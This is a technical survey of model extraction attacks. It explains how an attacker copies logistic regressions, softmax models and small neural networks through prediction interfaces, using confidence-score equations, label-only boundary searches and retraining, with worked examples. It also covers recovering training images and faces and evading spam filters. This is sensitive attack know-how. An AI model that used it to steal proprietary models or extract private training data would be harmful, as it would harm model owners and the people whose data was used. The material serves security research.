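# Query costs in model extraction: solving equations versus learning from labels

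## What a prediction interface reveals and how a copy is judged

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and observing its outputs, without seeing inside it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker who sees only the predicted category can still build a copy that matches the original on more than 99% of inputs. This took up to 100 times more queries than when the attacker also sees the model's numerical probabilities and can use them to set up equations and solve for its parameters.

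In this report, a model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. The input might be a loan applicant's income, age and debts, written as a list of d numbers, and the prediction might be whether the applicant will repay the loan. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets them so that the predictions fit a set of past cases. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in this literature, has one weight for each of the d input numbers plus one constant. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows these d + 1 parameters can reproduce the model.

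A company that has paid to train a model often keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets customers use the model through a prediction interface. Customers send an input, called a query, and receive a prediction, usually for a fee. Tramèr and colleagues reported that in 2016 Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction and Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand. The model behind the interface is the attacker's target model.

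### What comes back

Interfaces differ in how much they return. Take a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, and an input for which it computes the raw numbers 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. These raw numbers are called logits. To turn them into probabilities the model raises e to the power of each and divides by the total. From the richest output to the poorest, the attacker might then see:

| Output format | What the attacker sees |
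|---|---|
| Logits | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 |
| All probabilities | 0.7054, 0.2595, 0.0351 |
| Rounded probabilities, or only the top few | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04; or "A, 0.7054" |
| Label only | A |

The probabilities are called confidence scores. An attacker who sees unrounded probabilities instead of logits loses only the common level of the logits, since adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. Label-only access, which cryptographers call the hard-label setting, reveals less. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that multiplying every logit by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function of the input to all of them, changes no labels. Doubling the logits above, for example, changes the probabilities to about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, but the label is still A.

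When research on model extraction began, prediction services usually returned detailed output. Four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned confidence scores. Amazon gave 16 significant digits, and BigML, a smaller competitor, gave five decimal places.

Some interfaces go beyond logits and return an explanation of each prediction, such as the gradient, which records how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, report that a single gradient query reveals the whole weight vector of a linear model. In one experiment they cite, a copy of a small digit-recognising network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. They rightly object that researchers call all of these settings "black-box", since the settings share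 little beyond hidden parameters.

### Judging the copy

Tramèr and colleagues score a copy mainly by how often it gives the same label as the target. They measure this on realistic inputs held back from training (test agreement) and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space (uniform agreement). They found 10,000 uniform draws enough for a stable estimate.

Test agreement and uniform agreement can differ widely. Suppose a spam filter scores each message from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50, while a copy blocks everything above 80. If real messages all score below 10 or above 90, test agreement is 100%, but uniform agreement is only 70% because the filters disagree on every score between 50 and 80. If real messages are instead spread evenly between 48 and 52 and the copy's threshold is 51, uniform agreement is 99% and test agreement is 75%.

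Both cases occur in practice. Tramèr and colleagues copied decision trees from BigML's public gallery. On a spam-detecting tree, one version of their attack scored 100.00% on uniform inputs but 87.20% on real emails. The branches the attack missed evidently take up almost no room in the input space, yet at least one real email in eight falls into them. On a tree that predicts how people like their steak, the same attack did better on real data (92.45%) than on uniform inputs (86.40%).

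With images, agreement is usually higher on test pictures than on uniform inputs, and the gap can be very wide. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) trained copies of a network that sorts small pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the target on about 93% of test pictures and about 60% of uniform inputs, which for pictures look something like television static. The headline figure of 2016 also depends slightly on the choice of measure. For neural networks, the label-only attack reached 99.16% test agreement and 98.24% uniform agreement.

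Labels can also agree while the probabilities behind them do not. For this Tramèr and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities:

d(p, q) = ½ · (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

This distance runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. A copy that doubled the logits of the three-class model above would match it on every label, but the distance between their probabilities on the input in that example would be about 0.17.

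Functional equivalence, the strictest standard, requires the copy and the target to give the same output on every possible input. Their parameters need not be identical, and queries could not establish that they were. Jagielski and colleagues observe that in a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative total and pass positive totals through, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Sampling cannot establish equivalence either, since two models may match on 10,000 random inputs and differ in a small region that the sample missed. Checking is hard even when both sets of weights are available. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for it is known. When queries return only labels, equivalence can only mean that the labels match, so *End-to-End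 Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reports label agreement on a stated distribution of inputs, separately from the accuracy of the recovered parameters.

All these measures compare the copy with the target, whereas task accuracy compares it with the truth. A copy that corrects the target's mistakes therefore gains accuracy but loses agreement with the target. Researchers have been careless about which kind of measure they report. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no measure that all of them used. The better recent work reports both kinds. For example, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, reports a copy's capability and its fidelity, the usual word for agreement with the target.

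### What the copy is for

How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants from it. The simplest motive is to stop paying for queries. Anyone who expects to send a logistic regression more than d + 1 queries will save money by extracting it first and running the copy themselves. They need high test agreement on the inputs they actually have. A competitor who wants to sell a rival product needs even less, only task accuracy, because the competitor's customers gain nothing from a copy that reproduces the target's errors.

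Someone trying to get spam or malware past a filter cares about the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, and mainly about the part near the messages they hope to send. Overall agreement between the copy and the target is a poor guide to how well the copy serves this purpose. Tramèr and colleagues describe concurrent work by Papernot and others that accepted about 80% test agreement and found that inputs crafted to fool the copy still fooled the target with high probability. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore treat this carry-over, called transferability, as a separate measure. They warn that scores from different papers are not comparable, because larger alterations to the input transfer more easily regardless of the copy's quality.

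An attacker after the training data wants a copy that matches the target's probabilities as well as its labels. Tests of whether a particular person's record was in the training set use the model's confidence, so they work better on a copy that reproduces that confidence more closely. Tramèr and colleagues also tried reconstructing faces from a model trained to recognise 40 people. They used 41,216 queries to build a copy whose probabilities were within roughly 0.001 of the target's in total variation distance, then recovered all 40 faces from the copy without further queries. The results looked the same as those from the target itself. Reconstructing the faces directly through the interface would have taken around 800,000 queries.

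Functional equivalence is more than any of these attackers needs, but it serves all of them and also lets an attacker examine what the network computes internally.

### Counting queries

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that fees and rate limits cap the number of queries an attacker can make. This cap is the query budget. Whether a budget is large depends on the number of parameters in the model, since 10,000 queries is a lot for a model with 50 parameters and very few for one with a million. Tramèr and colleagues therefore write the budget as α · k, where k is the number of unknown parameters and α is a multiplier. One of their targets sorts census records into five classes from 105 input features. It has 5 × (105 + 1) = 530 parameters, so α = 1 means 530 queries and α = 100 means 53,000. The factor of 100 in their headline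 is a ratio between two values of α. For multiclass logistic regression, equation solving succeeded at α = 1, or 260 queries on average, and the label-only attack passed 99.9% agreement at α = 100, or 26,000 queries on average.

Oliynyk and colleagues also favour counting queries relative to the size of the target or of its training set. They caution that a budget is the most that an experiment allowed, and the attack may have stopped improving long before reaching it. The α notation suits attacks that try to recover every parameter, but it is much less informative about attacks that imitate the target's behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.3 million queries on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, an α of roughly 0.007, and still obtained a copy more accurate than the same network trained on the public labels.

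When the attacker chooses the queries also matters. Some attacks fix them all in advance, often at random, and can submit them as a single batch. Adaptive attacks choose each query based on earlier answers. For example, an attacker can find the spam filter's threshold by trying 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, halving the range each time. Adaptive queries can be far more informative, but the attacker has to wait for each answer. At BigML's speed of about half a second per reply, an adaptive attack of 1,150 queries took Tramèr and colleagues over ten minutes. With either kind of attack, the attacker can usually invent inputs that no honest customer would send. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, treat this freedom as what separates extraction from most ordinary learning, where examples come from the world as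 it is.

### Knowing the kind of model

In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' definition of a successful attack, the attacker receives a description of a class of models (all logistic regressions on d inputs, for example), makes at most q queries to a target from that class, and then produces a copy. The attack succeeds if, for every target in the class, the copy's error stays below a threshold ε with at least a stated probability. The definition allows any measure of error, provided it is chosen beforehand.

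The definition assumes that the attacker knows the model class. This is often realistic, because the service's documentation names it. When it doesn't, Tramèr and colleagues propose fitting a copy from each plausible class and keeping the one that agrees with the target on held-out queries. If the queries are chosen in advance, the same answers can be used to fit every copy, so a wrong guess takes more computing time but adds no query fees.

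Fitting the wrong model class and staying with it takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the census model using 530 queries and the right class. The copy's labels matched the target's on every tested input, and its probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁷. They then pretended not to know the class and fitted a neural network with 111,005 parameters to the same target. With ten times as many queries, the network matched the target on 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities differed by about 10⁻².

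The term "agnostic" can be confusing here. Tramèr and colleagues describe a label-only attack that trains a new model on the target's answers, which this report calls a retraining attack. They say it was inspired by the "agnostic learning algorithm" in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994). Agnostic learning doesn't assume that any model in the chosen class fits the answers perfectly. But when the target belongs to that class, the target fits them perfectly, and the problem is called realizable. Cohn and colleagues studied this realizable case. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes their technique as a method for realizable problems and says that others later derived agnostic methods from it.

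## Solving for the parameters from confidence scores

### Logistic regression

When the attacker knows the model class and the interface returns confidence scores, copying a model can come down to school algebra. Logistic regression is the clearest case. Write the d input numbers as a list x, the d weights as a list w, and the constant, usually called the bias, as β. The model first computes a logit,

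t = w · x + β,

where w · x is the weighted sum of the inputs. It then turns the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, and the attacker can run the conversion backwards:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β.

The attacker chose x and the interface returned p, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. The equation is linear in these unknowns because it multiplies them by known numbers and adds the results. Each query supplies one equation, so this attack, the simplest of the equation-solving attacks, can determine all d + 1 parameters from d + 1 suitable queries.

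Suppose the target has two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three queries:

| Query | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The scores have only four decimal places, which introduces an error of less than 0.001 in the computed weights.

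The queries must not be redundant. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the third equation would have been 2w₁ + β = 4.5, which follows from the first two, so w₂ would have remained unknown. With two inputs, the three query points must not lie on one line; with three inputs, the four points must not lie in one plane, and so on. Points drawn at random from a continuous range almost never line up this way, so the attacker can pick all the queries in advance. Fewer than d + 1 queries are never enough, because infinitely many combinations of weights and bias would fit the answers.

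Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regressions for six two-class data sets with between 2 and 112 input features. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same label as its target on all tested inputs, whether realistic or drawn uniformly at random, and the probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹ in total variation distance. For a given set of input features, the number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this is awkward for a service that hopes to recover the cost of training through prediction fees.

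### More than two classes

Softmax regression extends the model to c classes. Each class i has its own weights wᵢ and bias βᵢ, which produce a logit tᵢ. The model exponentiates the c logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities, as in the three-class example of the previous section, so every probability depends on all c(d + 1) parameters.

Tramèr and colleagues treat the answers as a non-linear system of equations and solve it numerically. They start with a guess at the parameters and adjust it step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the target's. They add a small penalty on large weights, which guarantees that the loss has a single lowest point, so the search cannot get stuck at any other low point. The procedure is close to ordinary training, with the target's probabilities in place of labels, and an attacker can adapt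 standard software to run it. One query per parameter was enough, and the largest target, which recognises ten handwritten digits from 64 pixels, took 650 queries.

One query per parameter is more than the problem requires. Dividing the probability of class i by that of class j cancels the total that both share, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = tᵢ − tⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (βᵢ − βⱼ).

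The result is again a linear equation. In the three-class example, the logits were 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities were 0.7054, 0.2595 and 0.0351. ln(0.7054 / 0.2595) is 1.00 and ln(0.7054 / 0.0351) is 3.00, which are the gaps between the first logit and the other two. With one class as the reference for all the others, every query yields c − 1 linear equations, one for each remaining class. Each of those classes has d + 1 unknown differences from the reference, so the same d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them.

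The attacker obtains only the differences between the classes' parameters, but these determine the probabilities. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights, and the same number to every bias, shifts all the logits for a given input equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker can therefore set the reference class's parameters to zero, and the copy will still return the target's probabilities on every input.

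Using log-ratios reduces the number of queries from 530 to 106 for the census model, which has 105 features and five classes, and from 650 to 65 for the digit recogniser. The 2016 query counts are therefore higher than softmax regression requires by a factor of c, the number of classes. They also understate the advantage of scores over labels. The label-only attack used 100 queries per parameter, or 53,000 for the census model, which is 500 times the 106 required with log-ratios.

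The experiments hint that extraction can take fewer queries than the model has parameters. With 265 queries, half the number of parameters, Tramèr and colleagues obtained a copy of the census model that matched 99.96% of its labels on test data and 99.75% on uniformly random inputs. Since 265 is well over the minimum of 106, the answers probably already determined the model. The small mismatch more likely came from the numerical search, where the penalty on large weights pulls the solution slightly away from the target.

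The shortcut fails for one-versus-rest models, another common way of handling several classes. Such a model contains a separate logistic regression for each class ("A or not A", "B or not B") and divides the c sigmoid outputs by their sum so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ = σ(tᵢ) / (σ(t₁) + … + σ(t_c)).

Dividing pᵢ by pⱼ still cancels the sum, but it leaves σ(tᵢ)/σ(tⱼ), and the logarithm of that ratio is not linear in the logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give a log-ratio of 0.19, while logits of 3 and 2, equally far apart, give 0.08. If the interface returned the sigmoid outputs before dividing them by their sum, each class would be an ordinary logistic regression and d + 1 queries would again be enough. After that division, the attacker gets only c − 1 independent numbers per query for c unknown logits, and must combine many queries in a numerical fit.

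Such a fit still works well. For a one-versus-rest version of the census model, Tramèr and colleagues reached 99.98% agreement on both measures with 265 queries and 100% with 530. Counting equations suggests a minimum of 133 queries, because the model has 530 parameters and each answer contains four independent numbers.

### Networks with a hidden layer

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each neuron in that layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid. A softmax regression then takes the neurons' outputs as its inputs. Tramèr and colleagues used 20 hidden neurons, which on the census data gives 20 × 106 = 2,120 parameters in the hidden layer and 5 × 21 = 105 in the output layer, or 2,225 in all.

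Log-ratios still remove the softmax, but they leave a weighted sum of neuron outputs that the attacker cannot see, each of which depends on more unknown weights through a nonlinear function. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit the parameters numerically. The loss has many low points, some of which are harmless because renumbering the neurons reorders the parameters without changing what the network computes. Others are local minima where the copy still differs from the target but every small adjustment makes the fit worse.

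The targets in the following results all predict race from the census records (the Adult data set).

| Target | Parameters | Queries | Test agreement | Uniform agreement | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% | 2.6 s |
| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 3.1 s |
| One hidden layer | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% | 155 s |
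| One hidden layer | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% | 168 s |
| One hidden layer | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% | 195 s |
| One hidden layer | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 89 s |

The results for the network were weaker even when there were more equations than unknowns. Five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers, so 1,112 queries supply 4,448 equations, twice the number of unknowns. Yet the resulting copy disagreed with the target on more than 5% of uniform inputs. With 11,125 queries, there were 20 equations per unknown, and the disagreement fell to 0.01%. The extra equations seem to help the search for the parameters, presumably because wrong values that happen to fit a few thousand equations are unlikely to fit 44,500. The run with the most queries was also the fastest, converging after 490 of the 1,000 passes allowed through the data.

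Across all the multiclass data sets, copying networks of this kind with more than 99.9% agreement took 5,410 queries on average, or about five per parameter. Reaching 100% agreement on the tested inputs took 54,100, or about fifty per parameter.

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) studied how often such a fit gets stuck, using small target networks that they had designed to be hard to imitate. They gave each copy 30,000 input-output pairs. For a target with four inputs and four hidden neurons, they trained 20 copies of the same size from different starting points, and all 20 got stuck.

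Martinelli and colleagues make the search less likely to end in a bad local minimum by training copies with several times as many neurons as the target, because a larger copy has many more ways to reproduce the target exactly. The attacker trains several such copies and compares the weights going into their neurons. Neurons that reproduce one of the target's neurons recur across the copies, while surplus neurons differ between them. The attacker keeps one neuron from each recurring group, which leaves a network of about the target's size, and then fine-tunes it. Using copies four times as wide as the target, Martinelli and colleagues recovered 118 of 150 artificial targets. They also recovered a digit recogniser with 256 sigmoid neurons. Their version had 8% too many neurons, but its weights pointed in almost the same directions as the originals.

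In the four-neuron case, then, the answers contained enough information to recover the parameters, and the obstacle was the search. The method needs the target's numerical outputs, and it takes so much computing that Martinelli and colleagues applied it only to small networks. They do not establish how many queries it requires.

There is also a way to get at the hidden weights more directly, using calculus. One output of a hidden layer, before any softmax, has the form

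f(x) = a₁φ(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + a_mφ(w_m · x + b_m),

where m is the number of neurons, φ is the neurons' curve, and each neuron j has weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. Differentiating twice with respect to the inputs gives a d × d table of second derivatives:

H(x) = a₁φ″(w₁ · x + b₁) w₁w₁ᵀ + … + a_mφ″(w_m · x + b_m) w_mw_mᵀ.

Each term contains a matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ, which holds the product of every pair of neuron j's weights. Choosing a different input or output changes only the coefficients of these matrices. An attacker who has estimated H for several inputs or outputs therefore has several linear combinations of the same matrices, and can search for the one set of matrices that fits them all.

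An attacker can estimate H using only ordinary queries, by comparing the output at one point with the outputs a small step away to see how the function bends. This takes 2d² + 1 queries: one at the point itself, two for each input number and four for each pair of input numbers. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, applied the method to blocks inside image classifiers built on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. For a block with 64 inputs, they needed 8,193 queries. Each query returned all of the block's outputs, so the same queries gave them 16 different mixtures. The recovered weight directions had an average alignment with the true ones of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the type of curve, where 1 would be perfect. They fitted the remaining parameters with further queries and put their copy of the block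 into the original classifier, which then gave the same label as before on more than 92% of pictures.

Hasan and Vassilev assumed that the attacker can feed numbers into a block in the middle of the model and read its raw output. An ordinary prediction interface allows neither, although a system that runs different parts of a model on different machines might. The method also requires a smooth curve. ReLU neurons have no curvature to measure, and attacks on them look for the kinks where they switch on. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), that approach would fail on smooth curves.

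### Training examples among the unknowns

In one type of model, solving for the parameters means recovering training data. Kernel logistic regression computes its logits by comparing the input with stored examples x₁, …, x_s from the training set:

tᵢ = aᵢ₁K(x, x₁) + … + aᵢₛK(x, x_s) + βᵢ.

The function K measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The model's formula contains the stored examples as well as the weights, so an attacker who solves the equations obtains both.

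Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a digit recogniser that stored 20 training pictures of 64 pixels each. The unknowns were 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights and 10 biases, or 1,490 in total. They made 5,000 queries, each returning ten probabilities, which gave them 50,000 equations, and started the search from random pictures. The recovered pictures recognisably resembled the stored ones.

The attacker does not need to know how many examples the model stores. Guessing too high does no harm, because extra examples can receive a weight of zero. Tramèr and colleagues also tried guessing far too low, fitting ten examples to a model that stored 1,257. The resulting pictures looked like averages of the training digits in each class, so even this poor fit revealed something about the data. No prediction service offered kernel logistic regression at the time, which limits the result's practical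 importance.

### Amazon's hidden preprocessing

All these calculations assume the attacker knows which numbers enter the formula. A commercial service may transform a customer's input before passing it to the model, and in 2016 Amazon's did so without fully documenting how. Tramèr and colleagues trained models on Amazon's service through their own accounts and then tried to copy them from the outside.

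Some transformations make no difference to the attack. If a service subtracts an average from each input and divides by its spread, the logit is still a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a bias, and the attacker can solve for the new weights and bias. Amazon's default treatment of numerical inputs made the attack harder. It sorted the values in the training data into bins holding equal numbers of records and replaced each input with a set of yes-or-no inputs, one per bin. An age of 34 might become "yes" for the bin from 31 to 36 and "no" for all the others. Each bin has its own weight, so the logit changes in steps as age increases, which a model with a single weight for age could not reproduce.

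The attacker can find the bin edges with the halving search described earlier, varying one input and watching for a change in the score. Ten queries narrow a range of width 1 to less than 0.001, the precision that Tramèr and colleagues chose. Once the attacker knows all the edges, they can bin the inputs on their own computer and solve for one weight per bin.

Every age falls into exactly one bin, so an attacker cannot set the yes-or-no inputs freely and may struggle to get enough independent equations. Amazon inadvertently solved this problem by accepting incomplete queries and setting all of a blank field's inputs to zero. In a two-class model, the score for a query with a single field filled in therefore depends only on the bias and the weight of one bin.

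Tramèr and colleagues copied four models in this way, and all four copies matched their targets on every tested input. Copying a model trained on an artificial data set with two inputs took 278 queries. A model trained on a three-class flower data set took 644, and one that predicts income from census records took 1,485. These three totals include the search for bin edges, whose answers the attackers reused as equations. The fourth model, the digit recogniser with binning switched off, took the usual 650. The longest attack lasted about two and a half minutes.

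The researchers also had to find some details by trial and error, as they would an unknown model class, including how Amazon encoded categories and which multiclass formula it used. They concluded that Amazon used softmax regression, whereas BigML used one-versus-rest. The bin edges also reveal information about the training data. If there are ten bins and the lowest edge for age is 27, the attacker learns that about a tenth of the people in the training data were 27 or younger.

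### What the method depends on

Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, mostly on their own computers, with precise scores and a wide choice of inputs. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues attacked a model in public use, under less favourable conditions. The model, LORIS, is a logistic regression with 22 parameters that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to a type of immunotherapy. Anyone can query it through a form on a US government website.

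The form accepts only positive values, so the attackers could not set every input to zero and read off the bias. They instead compared two imaginary patients, x and x′, who differ only in feature j. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

wⱼ = (t − t′) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ),

where t and t′ are the two logits. With all the weights in hand, any one query gives the bias. This works whenever the attacker can change one input at a time.

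Precision was a greater problem. The form returns rounded probabilities of response, which Pareja Monturiol and colleagues could convert back into the model's scores only approximately. They tested the parameters recovered from these scores with a classifier that guesses which groups of patients a model was trained on. Given the parameters that LORIS's developers had published, the classifier assigned a probability of 1.0000 to the true training group and 0.0007 to a test group drawn from the same patient population. Given the recovered parameters, it assigned 0.9944 and 0.8138, so they were accurate enough to identify the training group but too noisy to rule out the test group.

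The effect of a rounding error depends on the score. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.005 shifts the logit by only 0.02. Near 0.99, the same error shifts it by between 0.4 and 0.7, and a score displayed as exactly 1 corresponds to no finite logit. Inputs that score near 0.5 are therefore best for the attacker. A larger distance between xⱼ and x′ⱼ also helps, because the formula divides the error by that distance, but a large change in an input tends to push the score towards 0 or 1, so the attacker has to balance the two effects.

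The attacker also has to know the model class, because every step uses the target's formula, and that formula has to be manageable. Zhao and colleagues say that exact recovery usually takes one to four queries per parameter for linear models. The log-ratio argument shows that softmax regression can need less than one query per parameter. Zhao and colleagues consider the equations for deep networks increasingly difficult to write down and solve, which is consistent with the difficulty that a single hidden layer already causes.

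The outputs must be numbers that vary with the parameters in a known way, but they need not be probabilities. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) mentions equation-solving attacks from 2019 on support vector regression, which predicts a quantity such as a price. The simplest form of that model returns the weighted sum itself, so the attacker has nothing to invert. The paper's own attacks use counterfactuals, which some services offer as explanations. For example, a counterfactual might give the smallest change to an application that would have turned a refusal into an approval. In a linear model, the shortest straight path to the decision boundary runs in the direction of the weight vector, so a single exact counterfactual can reveal that direction. The paper shows that a few well-chosen counterfactual queries recover the exact parameters.

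A confidence score helps an equation solver only if it varies smoothly. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, returns the same score for every input that ends up on the same branch, and the attacker cannot write that score as a formula in the thresholds and solve for them. If the model returns only a label, each query gives the attacker an inequality instead of an equation. In the two-input example at the start, the score for the query (1, 0) showed that w₁ + β = 2.5, while the label alone would have shown only that w₁ + β is greater than zero.

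## Working from class labels alone: boundary search and retraining

### Finding the boundary by halving

A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on. If the target is linear, an attacker can still obtain equations from labels, because the logit is exactly zero on the boundary:

w · x + β = 0.

An attacker can't tell from a single label that an input lies on the boundary, so they narrow down the boundary's location by running the halving search described earlier along the line between two inputs with different labels.

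The target in the earlier example has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, and both inputs here range from −1 to 1. The target labels (1, 0) positive and (−1, 0) negative, so its boundary crosses the line segment between them. Each query at the midpoint halves the segment containing the crossing, so eleven queries shorten it from 2 to 2/2¹¹, or just under 0.001. Eleven more queries between (0, −1) and (0, 1) locate another crossing to the same precision.

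| Line searched | Crossing | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) to (1, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | −0.25w₁ + β = 0 |
| (0, −1) to (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5w₂ + β = 0 |

The equations give w₁ = 4β and w₂ = −2β, and the positive label at (0, 0) shows that β > 0. The labels don't determine the value of β. The true parameters (w₁, w₂, β) = (2, −1, 0.5) fit, but so do (4, −2, 1), because doubling the logits doesn't change any labels.

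The boundary search took 22 queries, plus four to check the ends of the two lines, whereas three confidence scores gave all the parameters. The answer is also approximate. An error of 0.001 in the crossing at −0.25 changes the ratio of w₁ to β by about 0.4%, and each further decimal place takes three or four more queries per crossing.

The halving search is the core of an attack that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, devised against spam filters. In the example it was easy to pick lines that cross the boundary. With hundreds of features it isn't, and Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with only one positive and one negative input. The attack has four steps:

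1. Change the features of the positive input one at a time to match the negative input. At some point the label flips, so the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign.
2. Call this weight 1 or −1, since the overall scale is arbitrary, and search along the same feature for the boundary.
3. Move one unit from the boundary into the negative side. On the chosen scale, the logit there is −1.
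4. From this point, change each of the other features in turn, doubling the step until the label flips and then halving to locate the flip. If a feature has to change by s to make up the missing 1, its weight is 1/s.

Suppose the attacker starts from (1, 0), which is positive, and (−1, 1), which is negative. Changing the first input from 1 to −1 flips the label, so w₁ is positive and the attacker sets it to 1. The boundary is at (−0.25, 0), and the attacker moves one unit from there into the negative side, to (−1.25, 0). From that point, the label flips when the second input reaches −2, so w₂ is −0.5. The boundary equation then gives β = 0.25. All three values are half the true ones.

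This search left the range from −1 to 1. An attacker who has to stay within that range can step back a shorter distance, but small weights remain a problem because a feature with a thousandth of the first feature's weight has to move a thousand times as far to flip the label. Lowd and Meek's attacker chooses in advance the smallest weight worth finding and treats anything smaller as zero.

Lowd and Meek wanted to know how little a spammer could change a message to disguise it, and they sought the filter's weights only to find the most effective change. Many spam filters use features that only record whether a word is present, so an attacker can't search for the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two feature values. For such features, Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-hard.

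They could still evade the filter without learning all its weights. Their attacker starts with a message that the filter lets through, then repeatedly undoes one of the changes that separate it from the original spam, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. On filters trained on Hotmail messages, more than half the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. With a list of 23,000 words, the median attack took 119,000 queries on one type of filter and 261,000 on another. With lists of 1,000 words, the median was between 9,000 and 25,000.

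### Querying only where candidate models disagree

Line searches give exact equations only for linear targets, and each search reveals only one weight. A more general approach is to keep track of every model that could still be the target and to skip queries whose answers are already certain. This is the selective sampling of Cohn and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random input without querying it.
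2. Check whether any two models in the class fit all the answers so far but give this input different labels.
3. If there is no such pair, discard the input, because its label is already certain.
4. Otherwise query it, and rule out every model that gives the wrong label.
5. Repeat until few of the inputs drawn need a query.

Suppose a spam filter scores messages from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above an unknown threshold. Once an attacker knows that a message scoring 40 passes and one scoring 60 is blocked, the threshold must lie between 40 and 60. If scores are spread evenly, the attacker already knows how the filter will treat four out of five random messages. Querying at random would waste that share of the queries, and a larger share as the range narrowed.

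The attacker can also use the procedure to decide when to stop. The target is always among the remaining models, so any of them can be wrong only on inputs where they disagree. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, the copy differs from the target on at most 1%. This guarantee holds only in the realizable setting, since a single false answer would permanently rule out the target.

For linear classifiers, the check in step 2 is a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation problem. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* gives an exact test. An input x must be positive if the attacker can write it as

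x = (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …) − (v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + …),

where the p's are inputs already labelled positive, the n's are inputs already labelled negative, none of the multipliers is below zero, and the u's add up to exactly 1 more than the v's. The logit at x is then the same combination of the logits at the earlier inputs. It adds only quantities that are zero or more and subtracts only quantities that are zero or less, so it cannot be negative.

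In the two-input example, suppose the attacker knows that (0, 0) is positive and (−1, 0) is negative. Since (1, 0) equals 2 · (0, 0) − 1 · (−1, 0), it must be positive too. The attacker would learn nothing new from its label, although its confidence score revealed w₁.

Neural networks have no comparable test, because the set of networks that fit the answers is too large and irregular to describe. Cohn and colleagues approximated such a test by training two networks on the same answers. They also trained the first on random inputs labeled negative, weighted just enough to make it classify as few inputs as possible as positive. They pushed the second to classify as many as possible as positive, then queried only inputs on which the two disagreed.

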